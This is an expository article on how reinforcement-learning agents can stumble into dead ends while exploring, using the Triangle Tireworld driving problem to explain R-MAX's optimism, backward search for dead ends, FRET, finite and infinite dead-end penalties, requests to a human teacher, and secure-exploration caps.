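# Learning to avoid dead ends during exploration in model-based reinforcement learning

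## What a dead end is and why exploring agents fall into them

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to behave by acting and observing the results. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also estimates how its surroundings respond to its actions and uses that estimate to plan. To build the estimate, it has to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know, and some of them may put the goal permanently out of reach. Researchers in automated planning call such a situation a dead end. For example, a car that gets a flat tyre on an empty road, with no spare in the boot, won't reach its destination, however well the driver plans from then on.

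Robots run into dead ends in ordinary work. *Finding Safe Policies in Model-Based Active Learning* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2014) describes a robot arm that learns to assemble an industrial piece from pegs, a shaft and some plates. If the arm grasps a round peg badly, the peg falls and often rolls out of reach, and the robot can no longer finish the assembly. The robot starts with no knowledge of what its actions do, so it cannot predict which grasps will lead to a dead end.

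### Acting, learning and planning

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. It depends only on the present state and action, and earlier history makes no difference (this is what "Markov" means). A policy, written π, assigns an action to every state. Its value in a state s is the reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

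V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], where s₀ = s

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 received after four steps is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. In the relevant tasks, some states are goals, and an attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches one.

If an agent knew the transition probabilities, it could give them to a planner, a program that computes a good policy from a model. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know them. *Learning relational models with human interaction for planning in robotics*, a 2016 doctoral thesis by Martínez Martínez, describes the model-based approach as a loop. The agent observes its state, updates its transition model from all its experiences so far (triples of state, action and next state), computes a policy with the planner, executes the action the policy prescribes, then repeats. In the simplest case,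 the agent updates the model by counting. If 7 of 20 moves ended in a puncture, the estimated chance of a puncture is 0.35.

Model-free methods learn from rewards directly, without a transition model. They need less computation but many more experiences, so they suit a robot poorly when every action is slow. A model's accuracy, however, depends on the experiences used to learn it. Each time through the loop, the agent therefore has to choose between exploitation, which means acting on its best plan, and exploration, which means trying something to improve the model, and dead ends make that choice dangerous.

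### What counts as a dead end

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state from which even the best policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. Under this strict definition, a state with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is very bad but not a dead end. Several other kinds of trouble look similar, and a learner that treats them all alike will either take needless risks or stop moving.

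An irreversible action is one after which the agent cannot get back to the earlier state. Such an action may do no harm. For example, the driving task used below has one-way roads in the version from *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026), so a car cannot simply reverse its last move. Driving from the start to a place with a spare tyre is then a good move, even though it is irreversible.

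An unsafe state is one from which the agent may soon reach a dead end but may also avoid one. Suppose a car has four good tyres but carries no spare, and there are no spares at its current location or the next. A puncture on the way to the next location would end the trip. If the car reaches a location with spares without a puncture, the danger is over.

Whether a state is a dead end is separate from how bad it is. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone who remembers only on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city. Hiring a business jet would be very expensive but would almost certainly get them there in time, while a cheap flight with a layover might make them miss the connection and the concert. A traveller who can still hire the jet is not in a dead end, however expensive it is. One who has missed the connection and has no other way to arrive in time is in a dead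 end, even though they have lost only the price of a ticket.

Whether a state is a dead end also depends on the goal. In Exploding Blocksworld, another benchmark that Martínez Martínez uses, a robot has to stack blocks in a given layout, and any block it puts down may explode and destroy whatever lies beneath. The robot can then neither pick up the destroyed block nor build on it. If the goal layout includes that block, the robot can no longer complete the task. Otherwise, the explosion is irreversible but harmless.

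Whether a state is a dead end also depends on the available actions. If the driver with the flat tyre can call a breakdown service, even at a hundred times the cost of an ordinary move, the state is costly but no longer a dead end. When the planner of an agent that is still learning finds no way to the goal, the agent may be in a true dead end, or it may be in a recoverable state and have a model that lacks some action or effect. The agent can't tell which from the planning failure alone.

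### The running example: Triangle Tireworld

Triangle Tireworld is a small driving problem that planning researchers have used since 2007, including in the International Probabilistic Planning Competition. Roads connect neighbouring places in a triangle, and a car has to get from one corner to another. Every move has a fixed chance of causing a puncture. Martínez and colleagues set it at 35%, while *Action Schema Networks* (2017) and *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) use 50%. The car starts without a spare, but some places have one. It can move to an adjacent place, load a spare if the place has one, or change a flat tyre for a spare.

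The designers put no spares on the short routes in order to penalize haste. The most reliable route is also the longest, along the outside edge of the triangle, and according to *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) it is the only one with a spare at every place. A problem of size n has (n + 1)(2n + 1) places, so the number grows from 6 at the smallest size to 231 at size 10. Even a planner with the correct model can go wrong. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* includes the domain as a worst case for its own method, because the method's intermediate targets can lead a greedy planner onto an unsafe road.

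Martínez Martínez describes states and actions with symbols. A literal is one elementary fact or its negation, such as at(place3) or ¬flat, and a state is a list of the facts that hold, with everything absent from the list counting as false. A rule describes an action by the conditions under which it applies and by its possible outcomes with their probabilities. In this notation the move action looks roughly like this:

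```
move(?X, ?Y):   at(?X) ∧ road(?X, ?Y) ∧ ¬flat
    →   0.65 :  at(?Y), ¬at(?X)
        0.35 :  at(?Y), ¬at(?X), flat
```

The question marks indicate variables. Replacing ?X and ?Y with two actual places gives the rule for one particular road, so this single rule covers the whole map. Its first line holds the preconditions: the car is at ?X, a road leads from there to ?Y, and the tyre is not flat. In both outcomes the car arrives at ?Y, and in the second it arrives with a flat tyre. The probabilities sum to 1. (The full format has one more outcome, for rare effects too messy to model, which this example can do without.)

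The dead end follows from the rules. Once "flat" is true, the car cannot move. Changing the tyre requires a spare in the car, and loading a spare requires one at the car's current location. So if the tyre is flat and there is no spare in the car or at its location, no action changes anything and the goal can no longer be reached.

All this is easy to see for someone who has the rules. The learner has to work them out by driving.

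### How optimism leads an agent into a dead end

An agent must decide how to treat the parts of the world it has not yet tried. One of the best-known proposals is R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced as a very simple algorithm with a strong guarantee. It follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means the agent assumes that anything it has tried too few times gives the highest possible reward.

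In the agent's initial model, every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to an extra, fictitious state where every action gives the maximum reward forever. The agent follows the best policy under this model and records the next state and reward after each action. Once it has enough records for an action in a given state, it marks that pair as known, replaces the initial assumptions about it with the observed frequencies, and plans again. The agent doesn't need to decide separately when to explore, because the high rewards assumed for untried actions lead an ordinary planner to try them. Each time it follows a plan, the agent either collects nearly optimal reward or learns more about the environment.

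Now put R-MAX in the car, with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere.

1. At the start there are two roads, one towards the short route and one towards the long route. The agent has tried neither. The model predicts the maximum reward for both, so the choice is arbitrary. Suppose the car takes the long route.
2. The move pays nothing. After enough such moves the agent marks this road as known, and the imaginary reward disappears from it.
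3. The short road still carries its imaginary reward, payable at once. Anything that lies beyond the known road is at least one step further off. The planner therefore picks the short road. The model contains no puncture there, since the agent has never driven there.
4. The car drives off and gets a puncture at a place without spares.
5. The agent has never been in this state before, so the model predicts the maximum reward for every action here too. The agent tries to drive, to load a spare and to change the tyre, each as often as the algorithm requires. Nothing happens.
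6. The model is now correct about this state. It pays nothing and no action leads out of it. The agent will never see the rest of the map.

Even when the computation is correct, an untried action that leads to a dead end has the same predicted value as an untried action that leads to the goal, and the algorithm requires the agent to learn by experience which is which.

Suppose someone tows the car back to the start for another attempt. Basic R-MAX keeps a separate record for each action in each state, so the fatal move has added only one entry to one record. Until that record is long enough, the agent will treat the road as unknown and take it again. A flat tyre one place further on is a different state, with an empty record and a prediction still at the maximum. Martínez Martínez concludes more generally that a learner will keep making an irrecoverable error until it has explored all the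 states that lead to it.

Agents can also fall into dead ends without optimism. The older E³ algorithm of Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives no imaginary rewards for ordinary actions. In a state it does not yet know, the agent takes the action it has tried least often, which eventually leads it onto the short road. Any method that tries every action in every state will do the same.

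### The assumption that there is always a way back

R-MAX and E³ are both proven to do nearly as well as possible after a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proofs assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. An ergodic world has no dead ends, so mistakes only waste time. The proofs therefore don't cover worlds where the same agent can strand itself on its first outing.

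Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, criticize authors for presenting ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They point out that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. A crashed robot helicopter cannot take off again by itself, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot get back up. In their small grid worlds, where squares differ in height and some moves are irreversible, an explorer adapted from R-MAX got stuck before it had seen the whole map.

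Brafman and Tennenholtz recognised this difficulty. They discuss a learner that starts in a state with one good action, where any other action leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, they write, no algorithm can be expected to guess the good action at once. They therefore measure a policy by its average reward from the worst possible starting state. Their theorem then holds without ergodicity, but in Tireworld the worst starting state is a car with a flat tyre and no spare, from which every policy earns zero, so an agent that earns nothing meets the standard. They think their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other.

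For worlds that are not ergodic, Kearns and Singh also propose guaranteeing a nearly optimal policy from whatever state the agent is in when learning ends. This guarantee is easy to meet for a car stranded in the middle of the triangle, but useless to it. They also remark that a learner judged by its long-run average reward can recover from its "youthful mistakes", because a poor start eventually averages out, though this only helps if the learner can get back to the rewards. Under discounting, the early losses still count.

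In simulation the problem is easy to overlook, because the experimenter can restart the program after every failure, providing a way out of the dead end that the task itself lacks. A simulated car that reaches a dead end loses only one episode, but a real helicopter may be destroyed.

### Every trial may be the last, and few trials teach little

An agent can lower its risk of reaching a dead end by exploring less, and fewer trials are welcome on a robot anyway, but the theoretical guarantees require extensive exploration. The proof for R-MAX requires the agent to try each action in each state at least (4NTR/ε)³ times before marking it as known, where N is the number of states, T the number of steps before a good policy's benefit shows, R the maximum reward and ε the tolerated error. With ten states, ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, that comes to 64 billion tries. Nobody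 would use this worst-case figure in practice, and Martínez and colleagues set the corresponding threshold at 2 in their Tireworld experiment.

They can require so few experiences because their learner counts them per rule instead of per state. Two moves on any roads count as two experiences of the move rule, and the learner then assumes that moving works the same way wherever the rule applies. This saves a lot of driving, but the learner can stop exploring before it has had a puncture. At a 35% risk of a puncture per move, the chance that two moves pass without one is 0.65², or 42%.

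An agent that has not yet had a puncture will have one on a later trip, but a gap in what it knows about the remedy is harder to close. Suppose the short route takes two moves and passes one place without a spare, while the long route takes four moves and passes three places that all have one. Let the reward for reaching the goal be 1 and γ be 0.95. A puncture on the last move doesn't count, because the car has then arrived. The table gives the value that a planner would compute for each route from three models.

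| What the learned model contains | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| No punctures | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Punctures, but no way to change a tyre | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Punctures and tyre changes | 0.59 | 0.73 |

A learner that has never had a puncture takes the short route because it is short. When it gets a flat there without a spare, it adds punctures to its model. It then prefers the short route even more strongly, because the long route now seems to offer three chances of getting stuck instead of one. To work out that the long route is safer, the learner must also know how to change a tyre. It can discover what that action does only by having a puncture where a spare is at hand, which never happens on the short route. Martínez Martínez reports this behaviour in a learner that had no flat near a spare in its early episodes. It kept taking the dangerous road because it did not know that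 tyres could be changed.

The assembly robot can fall into the same habit. When a peg lies flat on the table, the robot can try to pick it up and place it directly. This sometimes works, but when it fails, the peg may roll away. Standing the peg upright first is a separate action that makes the grasp safer, but a robot that has never needed that action does not have it in its model. Because the direct attempt sometimes succeeds, the planner can always find a plan, so a learner that looks for new actions only when it has no plan will not look for this one.

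## Computing dead ends from a model and deciding what they cost

An agent that has a transition model can work out which states are dead ends without visiting them. Suppose for now that the model is correct. For a policy π, let P^π(s) be the probability that an agent starting in state s ever reaches the goal. Kolobov and colleagues calculate it by adding up the chances of arriving for the first time after one step, after two steps, and so on. The best policy achieves

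P*(s) = max_π P^π(s)

and a state is a dead end exactly when P*(s) = 0. The difference 1 − P*(s) is the risk that remains however well the agent acts. In Triangle Tireworld, P* is 1 at the start, because the outside route has spares all the way, and 0 for a car with a flat tyre and no spare to hand. If the only road left were a two-move route without spares, P* at the start would be 0.65. (An agent without a planner has to estimate such probabilities from recorded experience instead.)

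*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines dead ends for a single policy, as states from which that policy never reaches the goal, though another might. For example, a flat tyre next to a spare is a dead end for a policy that never changes the tyre. If a learner has not yet discovered that it can change tyres, this is true of every policy it can choose, so P* for that state is 0 in its model.

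### Searching backwards from the goal

It is easier to find out whether P*(s) is zero than to calculate its value. Take a small version of the driving task with one stop on each road. Stop A, on the short road, has no spare. Stop B, on the long road, has one. (Further stops with spares would make the long road longer without changing the argument.)

| State | Where the available actions may lead |
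|---|---|
| Start, good tyre | Short road: stop A, with a good or flat tyre. Long road: stop B, with a good or flat tyre |
| Stop A, good tyre | The goal |
| Stop A, flat tyre | Nowhere, the car stays as it is |
| Stop B, good tyre | The goal |
| Stop B, flat tyre | Stop B, good tyre |

The search builds up a set of states, beginning with the goal.

1. Put the goal in the set.
2. Add every state with an action that may lead into the set. The two stops with a good tyre join.
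3. Do the same with the larger set. The start joins, because the short road may lead to stop A with a good tyre. Stop B with a flat tyre joins too, because the driver can change the tyre there.
4. Try once more. No state joins, so the search ends. Only stop A with a flat tyre remains outside, and it is the dead end.

From any state in the set, the agent can take the action that caused the state to be added, which has some chance of leading to a state added one round earlier. Repeating this can take it to the goal. From a state outside the set, every possible outcome of every action is also outside, so the agent can never reach the goal. Only whether each outcome's probability is above zero matters, not its exact value. A learner that estimates the risk of a puncture at 10% instead of 35% finds the same dead ends, but one whose model leaves out punctures may miss some.

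The search is quick when a computer can list all the states, but the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of facts in a symbolic description. Twenty true-or-false facts give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion. Planners therefore try to consider only some of them. *FONDANT* (2026) describes a planner that computes regions of states from which the agent can win. The planner removes states that the agent cannot reach from its starting point, and the resulting policy is provably still correct.

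A planner can also save memory by recognising dead ends from a few facts about the state. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) uses a program called SixthSense, which learns rules for this while the planner is running. In Tireworld, one such rule might be that a flat tyre with no spare in the car or at the car's location means a dead end. The rules are sound, meaning that every state they match is a dead end, but incomplete, because they miss some dead ends. The planner can discard a matching state without storing it. However, the rules are guaranteed to be sound only for the model in use, so if the model is inaccurate, they may be wrong too.

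Researchers in planning without probabilities use nearly the same definition, but they differ on whether unreachable states count. In *A Planning Compilation to Reason about Goal Achievement at Planning Time* (2025), a dead end is any non-goal state from which the agent can't reach a goal state. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) counts only states that the agent can reach from its starting point, and calls a policy safe if it never reaches a dead end. The narrower definition works well with a complete model. But a learner that has its first puncture is in a state that was unreachable in its model, and it still needs to know whether it can reach a goal from there.

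### Loops and the exact probability

If every route may fail, the agent needs the actual values of P* to choose between them. P* is 1 in goal states, and everywhere else it satisfies

P*(s) = max_a Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′)

The value of a state is the average value of the states that may follow the best available action, weighted by their probabilities. The standard way to solve such equations is value iteration, which starts with a guess for each state's value and repeatedly replaces it with the result of the right-hand side of its equation until the values stop changing.

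This can go wrong when states form a loop. Suppose two states x and y lead only to each other. The agent can never reach the goal from either, so P* is 0 in both. But the equations reduce to P(x) = P(y), which holds whenever both states have the same value, including any value between 0 and 1. If the program starts with 1 for both, every update gives 1 again, so it stops and reports both dead ends as certain to reach the goal.

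A car with a flat tyre and no spare is a one-state loop because every action leaves it as it was. Its equation is therefore P = P, so any starting guess stays unchanged. With a guess of 1, the program calculates 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 = 1 for the short road, which makes it look perfectly safe.

Starting with a guess of 0 avoids this error, because the estimates can then rise only where a path to the goal exists, but it requires keeping a value for every state. Starting high can save memory. If the initial values are never too low, a state that looks bad even with those values can't be part of the best plan, and the program may never need to store it.

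The 2011 paper by Kolobov and colleagues keeps the high starting values and repairs the damage afterwards. Their method is called FRET, for "find, revise, eliminate traps". For goal probabilities it works like this:

1. Update the optimistic estimates until they stop changing.
2. Draw a graph of the actions that look best under these estimates. Look for groups of states that lead to one another, contain no goal and have no arrow leading out. Each such group is a trap.
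3. If no action of any kind can leave a trap, the trap is permanent and all its states are dead ends. Set their values to 0.
4. If some action can leave it, the trap is transient. Give all its states the value of the best exit.
5. Repeat with the lower estimates until no traps remain.

Transient traps are less obvious. The paper gives the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor, where the aim is to maximize the probability of success and the actions have no cost. The operator can insert and raise the control rods indefinitely. Suppose the next step, taken with the rods inserted, succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise ruins the shutdown. If all estimates start at 1, moving the rods up and down keeps their estimates at 1, so the useful step looks worse than stalling. FRET finds the loop, detects that it has an exit, and gives both rod positions the correct value of 0.6. The two values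 are equal because the operator can move between the positions at no cost.

Kolobov and colleagues (2012) state that value iteration with this repair converges to P* from any initial guess. Large problems remain hard, however. With 2 gigabytes of memory, FRET solved the first six of 15 Exploding Blocks World problems from a planning competition, while ordinary value iteration solved the first four. FRET also solved the sixth problem faster than value iteration solved the fourth.

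Even when a loop is one the agent will eventually leave, the program has to decide when its estimate is close enough. Suppose each attempt to grasp a peg succeeds with probability 0.1, loses the peg with probability 0.1, and otherwise changes nothing. The true chance of eventual success is 0.5. After ten attempts, the robot has succeeded with probability 0.45 and is still trying with probability 0.11, so the chance of eventual success must lie between about 0.45 and 0.55. After twenty attempts, the range is 0.49 to 0.51.

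Sound value iteration uses this idea, but in a closed loop the probability of still trying never shrinks, so the range never narrows. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) extends the method to systems with such loops, including two-player games. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for games in which both players move at once. It too finds where play can get stuck forever and lowers the estimates there to the best value attainable by leaving.

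### Three kinds of problem

P* doesn't account for effort. The standard framework for goals with costs is the stochastic shortest path problem, which assigns a cost to each action and whose solution is the policy with the lowest expected total cost. It requires that the agent can reach the goal with certainty from every state. An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so if every policy risks a dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost and the planner can't tell good policies from bad ones.

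Kolobov and colleagues replace this framework with three classes of problem. In the first, SSPADE (stochastic shortest path with avoidable dead ends), dead ends exist, but at least one policy reaches the goal with certainty from a known starting state, as in Triangle Tireworld. The agent doesn't need to set a penalty for dead ends because it can avoid them entirely. A planner that searches outward from the start keeps raising the estimated cost of dead ends until the best plan no longer includes them. Ordinary value iteration over all states never finishes, since the costs of the dead ends grow without limit.

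In the other two classes, the agent may be unable to avoid dead ends. One, called fSSPUDE, gives them a finite price D, and the other, iSSPUDE, an infinite one. (UDE stands for "unavoidable dead ends".)

The finite price turns the choice of road in Tireworld into arithmetic. Let each move cost 1. The short route takes two moves, with a 35% chance of a fatal puncture at its one stop. The driver pays 1 for the first move and then, with probability 0.65, another 1 for the second. Otherwise the driver pays D. The expected cost is

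1 + 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × D = 1.65 + 0.35D

Suppose the safe route takes five moves on this map and changing a tyre has zero cost. The two routes have the same expected cost when 1.65 + 0.35D = 5, which gives D ≈ 9.6. The driver should take the safe route if being stranded is worse than about ten moves.

A learner's choice of road also depends on its estimate of the puncture risk, p, because the break-even penalty is 1 + 3/p. If the learner has had one puncture in ten moves, it estimates p as 0.1 and the break-even penalty as 31. With D set to 20, it takes the short road and expects a cost of 3.90, but the true expected cost is 8.65. If it has had no punctures, it estimates p as zero and takes the short road however large D is.

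Discounting also affects how much a dead end counts against a route, though less visibly. With a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the short route is worth 0.65γ² and the safe route γ⁵. The short route has the higher value whenever γ is below about 0.87. A designer who lowers the discount factor to make an agent hurry may therefore also make it accept a higher risk of dead ends.

### A state worse than a dead end

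The obvious way to use a finite price is to charge D whenever the agent enters a dead end, then stop. This has an odd consequence. Kolobov and colleagues imagine a state with a single action, which leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. The action itself costs ε(D + 1). The expected cost of the state is then

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

The state costs more than a dead end, even though the agent can still reach the goal from it. With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, the action costs 1.01 and the state costs 100.01. An agent that minimizes cost would prefer to be in a dead end. Choosing a larger D in advance does not prevent this, because one can construct such a state for any D.

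Their solution is to let the agent give up. Whenever the expected cost of going on is D or more, the agent pays D and the task ends. The equation for the cost J of a state becomes

J(s) = min { D, min_a [ C(s, a) + Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }

where C(s, a) is the cost of an action. This has the same effect as adding one action to every state that costs D and leads straight to the goal. The agent can then always "reach the goal", so ordinary shortest-path algorithms work again. They don't need a list of dead ends in advance either, since the cost of a dead end simply rises until it hits D.

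For the driver, the option to give up adds a third choice:

| Price D | Short route | Safe route | Best choice at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.35 | 5 | Give up and pay 2 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 5 | Short route |
| 20 | 8.65 | 5 | Safe route |

If the penalty for a dead end is below about 2.5, the trip isn't worth attempting. In the same paper's concert example, the equivalent choice is to stay home and lose the ticket.

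The cap removes the paradox, but a cost of D no longer shows whether a state is a dead end or whether reaching the goal from it would just cost at least D. An agent that needs to distinguish these cases must track P* separately. A finite penalty also controls the chance of success only indirectly. With D = 4, an action that costs 1 and has a 50% chance of reaching the goal, but otherwise leads to a dead end, has an expected cost of 3. An action that costs 3 and always succeeds has the same expected cost, so a planner that minimizes expected cost has no reason to prefer it. The same problem arises for agents that subtract a penalty from the rewards predicted by a neural world model.

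In some tasks, an agent can give up by handing over to a person. Andres's doctoral thesis on planning includes human help among the actions available to the planner. People can change the state or make observations that improve the agent's knowledge of it. Their help can turn a policy that might reach the goal into one that is certain to reach it. For the stranded driver, the cost of the breakdown service is a natural choice for D.

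### When no price is high enough

For some failures, any finite penalty seems wrong. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries some risk of death. If the penalty for death is infinite, every route has an infinite expected cost. The iSSPUDE criterion therefore prefers the policy with the higher probability of reaching the goal, and breaks ties by the expected cost of successful attempts.

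To calculate the cost of successful attempts, the planner first finds P*, removes the dead ends, and keeps only the actions that achieve P*. It then rescales the transition probabilities:

T′(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) × P*(s′) / P*(s)

This is the chance of moving to s′ given that the attempt will succeed. If the short road were the only road, P* would be 0.65 at the start and 1 at the stop with a good tyre. The rescaled chance of reaching the stop with a good tyre would then be 0.65 × 1 / 0.65 = 1, and a successful trip costs 2.

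The strict ordering has two drawbacks. A policy with a success probability of 0.651 is preferred to one with 0.650 even if it costs a thousand times as much. And because failed attempts don't count towards the cost, the agent has no reason to keep their cost low. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) compares iSSPUDE with minimum cost given maximum probability, a criterion that also puts success first but counts the cost of a failed attempt up to the moment when the goal becomes unreachable. On the short road, this gives 1.65 instead of 2, because 35% of trips end after one move. This second criterion is more realistic for a robot whose failed attempts use up time and battery.

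Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold above which a finite penalty for dead ends leads to the same policies as an infinite one. In the driving example, the threshold is the break-even penalty of 9.6. They know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, but consider it easy to guess by inspecting the problem. In their experiments with 21 competition problems, a penalty of D = 500 always gave a policy that was optimal under both the finite and the infinite penalty. Planning with this penalty was also at least ten times faster than solving the infinite-penalty version directly.

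The planner's speed depends on recognising dead ends early. If each update raises a dead end's estimated cost by 1, the planner needs 500 updates to reach a penalty of 500. With SixthSense and another heuristic that sets the estimated cost of most dead ends to the penalty D at once, even a penalty of 500 million slowed the planner by no more than a factor of 1.5. With both switched off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude.

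None of this gives a learner much help in choosing the penalty for a dead end. Choosing it by inspecting the problem requires knowing which failures are possible and how likely they are, and a learner starts out knowing neither.

### When the planner finds no plan

Gaps in a learner's model cause predictable errors in the backward search. The search collects states that can reach the goal, and this set can only grow as the model allows more outcomes. A missing action or effect can therefore make a recoverable state look like a dead end, but it can't hide a real one. A missing precondition has the opposite effect and can make a dead end look recoverable. If the learner has not noticed that driving requires an intact tyre, it will plan to drive out of a dead end and discover its mistake only when the action fails.

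The REX-D algorithm, from Martínez, Alenyà and Torras's *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations*, has to deal with this uncertainty. The robot first tries each action it knows until it has enough experience of it in the current kind of situation, and then it plans. If it finds no plan, it asks a human teacher to demonstrate the best action. The paper gives three possible reasons for the failure: an unnecessary precondition in a rule, a missing effect, or a real dead end.

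To help the teacher, the robot reports what seems to be blocking the task. It gets this from an excuse, a smallest change to the current state that would make the task solvable. In one sample message, the robot reports that it doesn't know how to remove a flat tyre, and in another, that it doesn't know how to remove "broken" from a table. The messages have the same form because in both cases the robot's model contains no action with the required effect. The teacher knows that people can change tyres, so they can tell that the first message reflects a gap in the model. If the task requires a repair that nobody can make, the second message describes a dead end.

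The robot can sometimes correct a wrong precondition by itself. Suppose it has only picked up blocks from a table and has concluded that a block must be on a table before picking it up. If this precondition rules out every plan, the robot looks for other rules that explain its past experiences at least as well. It replaces the suspect condition with another fact that is true now. If the new rules allow a plan, the robot adopts them without asking for help.

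In a real dead end, this procedure could presumably produce new rules that fit the old experiences but allow a plan that cannot work. Trying the plan would use up a few actions, but it would also provide evidence against those rules.

A planner may also fail to find a route because it stopped too soon. If the backward search on the small driving map had ended after its first round, it would have left the start outside the set. Similarly, if the only safe route takes five moves, a planner that searches only four moves ahead won't find it. Martínez and colleagues used Glutton, a planner for tasks with a limited number of steps, in their 2014 experiments. If an exhaustive search finds no route, the model contains none, but a search that runs out of time or depth may have missed one.

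Explanations of failure can also depend on the search limit. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) breaks an unsolvable task into waypoints, intermediate points that every path to the goal must pass, and identifies the first one the agent cannot reach as the cause of failure. In one test, a robot had to carry a consignment across a warehouse of six by six cells. The method found six waypoints with a limit of 12 steps but four with a limit of 17, because a longer limit allows more paths and fewer points are common to all of them. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), a longer treatment of the same method, attributes such extra waypoints solely to the depth limit. A learner can use the same comparison to test whether an obstacle comes from the search limit, since such an obstacle disappears when the planner gets more time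 or more steps.

The cases differ in what the robot can observe and in what the teacher does next:

| Why there is no plan | How it shows | What the teacher does |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | No known action removes the obstacle, and more planning time doesn't help | Confirms the dead end |
| Missing action or effect | Looks the same to the robot | Demonstrates the missing action |
| Wrong precondition | The robot has an action that would help, but a rule forbids it | Performs the action anyway |
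| Planner stopped too soon | A longer search finds a plan | Demonstrates a useful action, which the robot may already know |

REX-D has no separate procedure for the last case, but a demonstration can still get the robot moving. If the robot already knows the demonstrated action, it refines the rules for that action and plans again from the next state, which is closer to the goal, so the planner may now find a plan. The drawback is an unnecessary request to the teacher. In the 2014 method by Martínez and colleagues, what the robot learns from the failure also depends on the teacher's reply. The robot adds a newly demonstrated action to its model and continues, but looks for the cause if the teacher confirms a dead end.

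Martínez Martínez later built the request for help into planning, in an algorithm called V-MIN. The designer chooses Vmin, the lowest acceptable expected value, and adds an action to the model, "TeacherRequest", with exactly this value. The planner chooses it when no other action has a higher expected value. This closely resembles the option to give up at penalty D, except that the agent gets a demonstration. If the agent can no longer achieve Vmin at all, the teacher declares the episode a failure. Martínez Martínez calls this a dead end too, although it need not be one by the strict definition, since the agent might still reach the goal with a value below Vmin.

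All these methods rely on a teacher who knows the task. In their experiments, Martínez and colleagues assume that the teacher always demonstrates the best action. They expect the robot to cope with poorer demonstrations as long as these still lead to the goal, because it can explore further and ask again. If the teacher wrongly confirms a dead end, the mistake is harder to correct. The robot would stop looking for the missing action and start attributing the dead end to some harmless fact about the state. It would also keep overestimating risks, because it later judges an action by predicting each outcome and checking whether the planner can still reach the goal with the same incomplete model.

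## Estimating dead ends from recorded experience

The backward search in the previous section needs a list of the possible outcomes of each action. Nobody can write that list when the states are camera images or hospital measurements, so an agent has to estimate the danger from records of earlier attempts. These records show how each attempt ended but rarely when failure became unavoidable. In a video game, a character that walks off a bridge may fall for two time steps or fifty before the game registers a failure, and the player's button presses have no effect during the fall.

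Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the agent learn a second value function, for danger, in addition to the one for its task. It uses the same states, actions and transitions but different rewards, which are −1 for a move that ends the attempt in failure and 0 for every other move. The discount factor is 1. Let q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as safely as possible. Since an attempt can fail only once, −q(s, a) is the lowest probability of eventual failure that the agent can achieve after that action. In a dead end, this probability is 1 for every action.

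Without discounting, a failure counts as −1 however many steps after the fatal move it occurs. With γ = 0.95, a failure fifty steps after that move would count as −0.08, and the agent would rate slow failures as much safer than quick ones.

### A cap on risky actions

Fatemi and colleagues call exploration secure if, whenever an action leads to a dead end or straight to failure with probability λ or more, the agent chooses that action with probability 1 − λ or less. The agent isn't given these probabilities, or even a list of the dead ends, but it can use q to limit how likely it is to choose each action, and this limit is sufficient for secure exploration.

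Suppose it takes action a in state s. With probability P_D it lands in a dead end, and with probability F_D the attempt fails at once. Otherwise it may still fail later, even if it acts as safely as possible. Let M_D be the total probability of that happening. Then

−q(s, a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

M_D can't be negative, so

1 + q(s, a) ≤ 1 − (P_D + F_D)

An agent therefore meets the condition for every λ if it never chooses an action with a probability above a cap of 1 + q(s, a).

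Suppose the experimenter ends every stranded trip on the previous section's small driving map and records a failure. The short road has a 35% chance of a fatal puncture, so q = −0.35 and the cap is 0.65. The long road has a spare at its stop, so q = 0 and the cap is 1. *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application for the same method, describes a "secured random walk" that chooses each action in proportion to its cap. A driver following this rule takes the short road with probability 0.65/1.65, or 39%.

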